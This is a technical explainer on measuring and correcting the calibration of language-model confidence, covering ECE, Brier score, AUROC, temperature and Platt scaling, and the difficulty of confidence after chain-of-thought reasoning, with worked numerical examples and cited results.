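# Calibration of language-model confidence and its limits on multi-step reasoning

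## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, trace the idea to early work in meteorology, but it applies to anything that attaches probabilities to its answers, including language models. A model's confidence is a number between 0 and 1, offered as the probability that its answer is correct. A confidence value that could be trusted would be very useful, because a model's wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones.

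A model's confidence score is fairly simple to check when the answer is a word or a letter. Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, which makes their confidence harder to obtain and interpret.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If there were only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To produce text, the program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same model can give different answers to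 the same question.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Longer answers therefore tend to get smaller products regardless of quality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. Here that gives 0.95 again. Both 0.60 and 0.95 describe a particular string of text, not the probability that the answer is correct. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) stresses the difficulty that many strings can have the same meaning. For example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but the model splits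 its probability between them.

A base model learns only to predict the next token of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, people or an automatic checker score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A chain of thought, or chain, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents the output of such a model as a chain, then an answer, then a confidence that the answer is correct. This confidence applies only to the answer, which can be correct even if the chain contains a false step.

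A model can write out its confidence, or researchers can compute it from the token probabilities or by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many agree. The definitions that follow apply to all three methods, since they need only a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was correct.

### The definition

A confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c,

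P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers that get confidence c, a share c is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Later work on language models mostly reuses its definitions. The paper was also early in showing that a more accurate model can be less well calibrated. A small image classifier of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper, more modern one was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

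The word "calibration" is used for several things, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. A confidence estimate is a score for one answer to one question. A calibration method is a procedure that corrects such scores, such as temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. The calibration level is how closely the scores, corrected or not, match the observed share of correct answers. A model that "has been calibrated" has had a calibration method applied, but its scores may still be inaccurate. Hu and colleagues also distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which they define as how widely a model's probability spreads over all possible answers to a question. A model can be quite uncertain in this sense even if its final answer has no confidence score.

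A calibrated model can still be wrong. Three in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are incorrect, but the user can know that error rate in advance.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Researchers usually plot calibration in a reliability diagram. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and sort the answers into them by confidence. Each bin becomes a point, with the average confidence of its answers on the horizontal axis and the share of correct ones on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, because fewer answers were right than the confidence implied, and a point above it means underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only three answers.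 A histogram of the confidences alongside the diagram shows these counts.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are correct. Accuracy in the first group is 45/60 = 0.75, a gap of 0.15. In the second it is 24/40 = 0.6, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

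This example needed no decision about bins because the model used only two confidence values. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so the researcher has to choose the bin boundaries, and that choice can hide errors. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 answers at 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.09. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) criticizes binning for hiding opposite errors in this way and for the noise that comes from small samples.

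Narrower bins hide less miscalibration but make the estimate noisier. If ten answers at confidence 0.8 each have an 80% chance of being right, the number of correct ones will often be seven or nine, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between accuracy and confidence. With a thousand answers in the bin, the average gap is about 0.01. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance deviations cannot cancel, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. This bias is worst for well-calibrated models and few test questions, according to the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). Modern models' confidences also cluster in the top few bins, so some researchers use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports to be less biased than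 bins of equal width.

The number of bins matters more when the differences being compared are small. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two language models, LLaMA-3 and Aya, on questions in many languages. For the non-English questions, LLaMA-3's ECE stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 for every choice from 10 to 25 bins, a range too narrow to change any conclusion. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared much smaller errors. With 15 bins, the confidence that the models stated in words had an ECE of 0.037, and a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) had an ECE of 0.050. With 10 bins the figures were 0.033 and 0.034, so the stated confidence's apparent advantage almost disappeared. Differences of about a hundredth in published ECEs deserve little weight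 unless they persist when the number of bins changes.

When confidence can take any value in an interval, nearly every answer has a unique confidence, and one right or wrong outcome is very little evidence of the chance of being right at that exact value. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that makes this limit precise for a squared version of ECE. If the model's confidences cover an interval around some value c, then for any estimator there is a distribution of data on which its average estimate is off by about c(1 − c)/2 or more. This bound is 0.125 at c = 0.5, and adding test questions does not reduce it. The bad cases are ones in which accuracy jumps up and down as confidence rises, which seems unlikely for most models. For models whose accuracy changes more smoothly, they propose a method without bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's error (outcome minus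 confidence) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The average rises when neighbouring errors tend to share a sign, and chance variation cancels out.

### Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score, which doesn't require binning, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

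Its main attraction is that it is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best policy under it is to report the true probability. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and the reported confidence is c. The expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on c, and the squared term is zero only at c = p, so the expected loss is lowest only there and the rule is strictly proper. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper, including the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Its expected loss is p + c(1 − 2p), which is lowest at c = 1 for any p above one half. A model trained on that rule would learn to report certainty about every answer that was more likely right than wrong. Developers who train models to report confidence therefore look for proper rules, and the Brier score is a common choice.

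### Discrimination and AUROC

Confidence should also be higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones, so that a user can tell which answers to distrust. This property is called discrimination, and a model can lack it even when its average confidence is right. Geng and colleagues distinguish relative confidence, which only has to rank answers, from absolute confidence, which has to match how often answers are correct.

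The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Confidence that carries no information therefore scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

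The 100 answers in the example include 69 correct and 31 incorrect ones, which makes 2,139 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, so the model's confidence is only a little better than chance at picking out its errors.

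If every one of those answers instead gets the same confidence, 0.69, the model's overall accuracy, they all fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is exactly zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't use it to judge which answers are more likely to be correct. Several papers use a version of this counterexample. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer.

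The same 100 answers, with four ways of assigning confidence to them, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as in the example | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 and 0.6, after correcting the overconfident group | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 for every correct answer, 0.3 for every incorrect one | 0.51 | 0.276 | 1.00 |

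The Brier score reflects both properties, which makes it a good overall measure and a poor diagnosis. In the table it prefers the useless constant to the model's original confidences, because the constant avoids the overconfidence and there was little discrimination to lose. It rates the last row worst of all, although a user who knew to draw a line at 0.35 would catch every error. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the parts:

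Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with the same confidence (despite the name, lower is better). Resolution measures how far the accuracy of those groups departs from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates more accurate groups from less accurate ones. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers. For the original confidences in the example, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222.

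Real models show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, and compared the confidence the models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On the 842 questions with complete measurements, the models were right about 28% of the time. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a good ECE because it clustered near the average accuracy, much like the constant in the third row of the table. High accuracy can similarly make ECE misleadingly low, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives this caution about its own use of the measure. A model that is right on 95% of questions and reports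 0.99 on all of them has an ECE of only 0.04.

If a correction to the scale of confidence scores always maps a higher score to a higher score, it keeps the answers in the same order. It therefore does not change AUROC, which depends only on that order.

### Calibrated on which questions?

The probability in the definition runs over some population of questions, and a model that is calibrated on one population may be badly off on another. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to 100 history answers, of which 90 are right, and to 100 mathematics answers, of which 70 are right. On the mixture it is perfectly calibrated. A student who uses it only for mathematics has an overconfident model, and nothing in the pooled figure would reveal it. (Calibration within every such group is a stricter demand, and some correction methods aim for it.)

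Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. On the full set of questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, and AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English. He then kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. Against that set, ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages, and the gap in AUROC nearly closed because the models' confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers poorly on the hard English questions. On the hardest tenth of those questions, English AUROC was 0.54. The choice of questions alone therefore determined which language looked better calibrated. A reported ECE or AUROC means little without a description of the test set, and comparisons between models that answered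 different questions should be treated with the same caution.

### Relying, checking and abstaining

Confidence is useful when someone has to decide what to do with an answer. Suppose acting on a correct answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 2, and discarding the answer scores 0. At confidence c, acting scores c − 2(1 − c) on average, which is better than discarding only when c is above two thirds. Suppose also that checking the answer first loses 0.2 points and catches every error. Checking then scores c − 0.2 on average. The best policy is to act on the answer without checking when c is above 0.9, check it when c is between 0.2 and 0.9, and discard it when c is below 0.2.

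Those thresholds assume that the model is calibrated. If it assigns 0.95 confidence to answers that are right 75% of the time, the user skips the check and gets 0.25 points per answer instead of 0.55. When models act without a person reading each output, nobody may notice the loss, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that one component's overconfident mistake passes into the next step. Developers seldom publish calibration metrics. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports on major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found none.

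A model with well-calibrated confidence may still have to abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly if its confidence does not separate correct answers from wrong ones well. Grimbly measured the share of questions in African languages that a model could answer, most confident first, while keeping its error rate at the English level. The share was 7.6%, compared with 51% under a perfect ranking of the same answers. Rescaling the confidences cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share.

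Yona and colleagues quantify the same problem with simulated data for a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5% of the answers it still gives. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and this share drops below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher. Most of the published AUROCs they reviewed for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85.

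## Rescaling a model's probabilities after training

Post-hoc rescaling adjusts a trained model's scores without changing the model. A developer runs the model on a calibration set of questions with known answers that were not used in training, and records each score and whether the answer was right. The developer then fits a function that predicts those outcomes from the scores, and applies it to the scores for new questions. Fitting takes little computation because the function often has only one or two adjustable numbers, and it can remove most of the calibration error on questions like those in the calibration set. Rescaling helps much less when the answer follows a long chain of thought, because the developer is then rescaling the wrong probability.

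### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, applies to questions with two possible answers, such as yes and no. Let z be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Softmax then gives "yes" the probability σ(z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Platt scaling replaces this with

q = σ(az + b),

where a and b are fitted numbers. If a is between 0 and 1, it pulls probabilities towards one half, which corrects overconfidence. The number b shifts all of them towards "yes" or towards "no". At z = 2 the original probability is 0.88. With a = 0.5 and b = 0 it becomes 0.73, and with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 it becomes 0.62, which might suit a model that answers "yes" too often.

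Developers usually choose a and b to minimize the negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −log(p) over the calibration set, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong answer to a yes/no question, the loss is −log(0.01), or about 4.6, while the squared error in the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

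Platt scaling assumes that the correction has a particular S-shape, while isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose five calibration answers have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The outcomes at 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The fit is certain at both ends on the evidence of only one or two answers, which is why isotonic regression generally needs more data than Platt scaling.

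*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) uses a version of isotonic regression called Venn–Abers prediction, which also indicates how certain the fit is. For each new question, the method fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the true answer were "no" and once as if it were "yes". This gives two probabilities of "yes", p₀ and p₁. A wide gap between them means that the calibration set contains little data about scores in that region. The method combines them as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), so 0.70 and 0.74 become 0.71. On 10,156 yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, using Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, it gave lower calibration error than temperature scaling. Giovannotti and Gammerman also varied the temperature by hand and found that ECE for one way of scoring the answers was lowest near 1.8 and rose quickly on either side.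 Isotonic regression is not sensitive to temperature in this way because it uses only the order of the scores, which temperature does not change when there are two options.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

For two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Suppose a question has two options with logits 2 and 0. At T = 1, the top option's probability is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. At T = 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the top option's probability is 0.73. At T = 0.5, it is 0.98. As T grows, the two probabilities approach equality, and as T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. The top option stays on top at every temperature, so accuracy does not change.

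Some commercial models return probabilities but not logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum gives the same result as rescaling the logits. In the example, the square roots of 0.88 and 0.12 are about 0.94 and 0.35, and 0.94/(0.94 + 0.35) is again 0.73.

Temperature is the same parameter that users set to make generated text more or less varied. In calibration, it applies only to the reported probability, so the model can still generate text at a different temperature.

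For example, suppose the calibration set has 100 two-option questions, all with logits 2 and 0, and the model gets 73 right. The average loss at confidence q is −0.73 log(q) − 0.27 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.73, so the fitted temperature is about 2. Fitting is still easy when the logits vary. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T and has exactly one minimum if the calibration set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes the model completely certain. This could easily happen with an accurate model and a small calibration set. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

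Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017, although Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues compared several methods on image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes, ECE was 0.165 before correction, 0.050 after isotonic regression and 0.013 after temperature scaling. They also tried matrix scaling, a much more flexible method that multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted list of shifts. With 100 classes, they had to fit 10,100 numbers on 5,000 images, and ECE rose to 0.255. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and shift, reached 0.013, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as using a single temperature. On the document classifiers, temperature scaling did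 about as well as the other methods, and it made no improvement on one dataset where ECE was already below 0.01.

Rescaling with a single number works well, which suggests that these networks were overconfident in a fairly uniform way. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by making those correct predictions more confident. In one training run, test loss rose in the later stages while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as its answers improved.

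### Rescaling and ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope a keeps the scores in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because its flat steps map some different scores to the same value, but it never puts a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence, because the top option's new probability depends on all the logits. Suppose one question has logits 1, 0, −10 and −10, so that only two options are plausible, and another has logits 2.2, 0, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, but at T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.50. The second question's confidence falls more because the higher temperature raises the probabilities of all three of its other options. A fitted temperature can therefore raise or lower AUROC a little.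 Temperature scaling still uses only the logits, so two questions with identical logits get identical confidence at every temperature.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only rescaling linear in the logits that never changes the model's top answer. A linear method with more parameters will therefore change some top answers, which may lower accuracy, so a more flexible method that preserves them all must be nonlinear.

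Scores can also be too coarse to rescale usefully. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) examined the probabilities that several models gave on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Any rescaling function must map all of a model's 1.0 scores to the same value. After rescaling, GPT-4o had a low ECE of 0.048 on the exam, but nearly a quarter of its answers remained tied.

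### What post-training did to token probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training disturbs calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The pre-trained model's points lie close to the diagonal, and OpenAI describes it as highly calibrated. After post-training, the points depart from the diagonal, and OpenAI reports that calibration suffered significantly. The plot covers the probabilities of all four options, not only the one the model chose, so it measures something broader than confidence in the final answer. The model also answers directly with a single letter, without a chain of reasoning.

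Despite this, a model can be fairly well calibrated on some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. This difference is much larger than one would expect from post-training alone, and the paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

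These models are now old, but later experiments on small open-weight models found the same kind of overconfidence after post-training, though its size varied widely. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on human preferences, and their ECE on multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.058 to 0.335. Preference training rewards responses that people like, which does not require token probabilities to match how often answers are correct.

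### Why a fitted temperature transfers poorly

A temperature that corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions may not correct it on another. Suppose again that the logits are always 2 and 0. On questions where the model is right 73% of the time, the best temperature is 2. On easier questions, where it is right 88% of the time, the best temperature is 1, and keeping T = 2 makes the model underconfident by 15 percentage points. On harder questions, where it is right 60% of the time, the best temperature is about 4.9. The logits are the same in all three cases, so a developer cannot use them to choose the temperature.

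Jin and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions from four exams. They compared a temperature fitted on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, with one fitted on questions like those in the test.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from general data | ECE, temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
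| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions worked well for every model. The temperature fitted on general data made two models worse, helped one slightly and happened to be almost ideal for OLMo. A developer without labelled examples from the new task would not know in advance which result to expect. Calibrating a classifier for one fixed task is easier because the developer can collect examples of that task, whereas people ask a general-purpose language model about almost anything.

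### Versions for language models

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that most tokens in a response are not answers or facts. A single temperature fitted on whole responses therefore mainly suits the ordinary connecting words, and it can leave the few important tokens overconfident. Their method, ATS, adds one small network layer that takes the model's last hidden state (the list of numbers from which the model computes the logits) and outputs a separate temperature for each token. ATS multiplies all the logits for a token by the same number, so the order of the candidate tokens does not change.

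They trained the layer on Alpaca instructions with responses from GPT-4. When the model's top token matched the response, the loss rewarded a higher probability for it. When the top token did not match, the loss pulled all probabilities towards equality:

loss = −(1 − α) log(q_y) if the top token is correct,
loss = −(α/V) Σᵢ log(qᵢ) if it is not,

where q_y is the rescaled probability of the correct token y, V is the size of the vocabulary and α sets the balance between the two cases. Ordinary training would instead push up the correct token even where the model had preferred another one. Since a temperature cannot change the order of the tokens, this can end up raising the confidence of a wrong answer.

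On MMLU, the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a single temperature fitted to the same training data, and 0.125 with ATS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. These are large improvements, and ATS used no examples from either test. The Brier scores are less impressive. The model was right 32.2% of the time on TruthfulQA, so a constant confidence of 0.322 would have a Brier score of 0.322 × 0.678, or 0.218, which is better than the 0.264 for ATS. ATS was worse than the matching constant on this test for all three models that Xie and colleagues tried, although choosing the constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance. On MMLU, ATS beat the constant for Llama-2-7b-Chat, with a score of 0.227 against 0.249.

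Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict one temperature for a whole task instead. The developer needs a collection of the task's prompts but no correct answers. A small network takes the features that the language model computes for each prompt and outputs a positive number, and the average of these numbers over all the prompts is the task's temperature:

T_task = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(features of prompt n),

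where ψ is the small network and N is the number of prompts. To train ψ, Shen and colleagues used several other tasks with known answers and minimized the negative log-likelihood at the predicted temperatures, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1. In effect the network learns which kinds of prompt tend to make the model overconfident.

They report that predicting one temperature per dataset calibrated better than predicting one per question, probably in part because averaging over many prompts reduces noise. The method slows the model by only about 0.5%, and a network trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. But the network must have been trained on tasks similar to the new one. Because every question in a task shares one temperature, the method can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones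 within that task.

Jin and colleagues retrain the model's weights, so their method, CALM, is not post-hoc rescaling. It solves a bilevel problem, with one optimization nested inside another. The inner problem trains the model to predict correct answers, using a loss that scales and shifts each vocabulary token's logit by its own adjustable amounts. The outer problem chooses those amounts to make the model's predictions on separate questions as spread out as possible, which requires no labels for those questions. Spreading out the predictions counteracts overconfidence, while training on correct answers keeps the model from becoming uniformly uncertain about everything. An exact solution would require second derivatives over billions of weights, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only first derivatives.

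When trained on general data, CALM had an ECE on the multiple-choice questions of 0.105 for Llama, 0.038 for Vicuna, 0.088 for OLMo and 0.082 for Mistral. These were lower than the ECEs from temperature scaling with the same data for every model except OLMo. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. When similar questions were available, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models and left accuracy unchanged. A developer with a few labelled examples of the real task therefore has little reason to use anything more complicated than temperature scaling.

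There are two ways to apply a temperature to an answer longer than one token, and they can give different results. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely continuations follow A but one follows B. Applying T = 2 to each token separately gives B a probability of 0.45. Applying it to the eleven complete sequences gives B about 0.21, because a higher temperature moves probability towards the ten less likely sequences that begin with A. Programs apply the temperature token by token because there are too many possible sequences to list. Mattei and Loureiro show that with this method a higher temperature can make the overall distribution less uncertain. They also distinguish calibration on the next token from calibration on the answer to a question, and a temperature fitted for one may not suit the other.

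### The probability after a chain of thought

All of these methods start from the probability that the model gives to its answer. When the model answers directly, this is P(answer | question), the probability of the answer given the question. When it first writes a chain, the probability it computes for the answer is P(answer | question, chain), which also takes the chain as given. The model's uncertainty over answers is a sum over all the chains it could have written:

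P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain).

Suppose that a model given an arithmetic problem writes a chain of reasoning that ends in 12 with probability 0.6 and one that ends in 15 with probability 0.4. After either chain, it gives the corresponding answer a probability of 0.99. A user who runs the model once sees either 12 or 15 with 0.99 beside it, but across both chains the probability of 12 is about 0.60 and that of 15 is about 0.40.

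By the end of a chain, the text usually already contains the result, perhaps in a sentence such as "so the total is 12", and the model only has to copy it. The 0.99 is a sensible probability for that copying step. It mostly reflects how clearly the chain settles on an answer, so an arithmetic mistake three lines earlier need not lower it.

Rescaling cannot recover the missing uncertainty. Suppose that on 50 questions every chain leads to the same answer, which is right 99% of the time, and on another 50 the chains split as in the example. Suppose also that 12 is right in 60% of the split cases and 15 in the other 40%, matching the model's overall probabilities. On the split questions, an answer from a single chain is then right with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The model's confidence is 0.99 on all 100 questions, but its accuracy averages about 0.755. A fitted temperature of about 4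 lowers every confidence to 0.755 (treating each question as having two options). The ECE is now zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because all the questions still have the same confidence. The overall probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.40 would have distinguished the easy questions from the split ones.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that nine open-weight models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, gave their answers after writing a chain of reasoning. The AUROC of this probability was 0.61 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 0.74 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.66 on BBH (a mixture of logic, mathematics and common sense). The probability therefore contains some information about correctness, especially on harder mathematics, where a model may still give its answer a low probability at the end of its chain.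 But its values were nearly useless as estimates of accuracy. Half the answers in each test were wrong, yet the average confidence in the answer's tokens was close to 1 for most answers.

The probability of the entire response, including the reasoning chain, could serve as the confidence score, but it is close to zero for almost any response because it is a product over hundreds of tokens. Li and colleagues found that it ranked answers better on the mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH, but mainly because wrong responses tended to be longer. The advantage shrank where right and wrong responses had similar lengths.

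### Approximating the sum from one chain

The sum over chains has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10,000³⁰⁰ chains of 300 tokens. The usual approach is to sample several chains and count how often each answer appears. Li and colleagues propose UQAC, a method that takes less computation. It is meant to estimate the sum from a single chain by concentrating on the few tokens that matter most to the answer.

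To find those tokens it uses attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every earlier token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Starting from the answer's tokens, UQAC takes the 16 heads whose weights are most concentrated on a few tokens. It reduces the weights of the ten most recent tokens, which tend to be high whatever their relevance, and selects up to three tokens with the highest combined weight.
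2. It repeats the search from the selected tokens, working backwards until it finds no new tokens in the chain. For an answer of 12, this might lead to the 8 and the 4 in an earlier line, and from there to the step that produced the 8.
3. It keeps at most ten of the tokens found, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's.
4. It considers alternatives to each of these tokens that the model gave a probability above 0.01. It changes one token at a time, leaves the others as they were, and adds up the joint probabilities of the answer and the key tokens over all the versions. On average there are only about seven versions, and the model can evaluate them in parallel.

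The results below are averages over the nine models. The second row uses the product of the probabilities of the answer and the key tokens, and omits the sum in step 4.

| Confidence | ECE on GSM8K, MATH, BBH | AUROC on GSM8K, MATH, BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability given the chain | 0.484, 0.437, 0.381 | 0.607, 0.739, 0.661 |
| Answer and key tokens, without the sum | 0.280, 0.216, 0.221 | 0.607, 0.680, 0.651 |
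| UQAC with the sum | 0.336, 0.258, 0.242 | 0.613, 0.695, 0.667 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.289, 0.158, 0.316 | 0.664, 0.795, 0.795 |

UQAC reduces ECE considerably but hardly changes AUROC, which even falls on MATH. The version without the sum over chains has a lower ECE than the full method on every test, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come from estimating that sum well. A simpler explanation is that multiplying in more probabilities below 1 lowers the confidence of nearly every answer, which reduces ECE because these models were badly overconfident on these tests.

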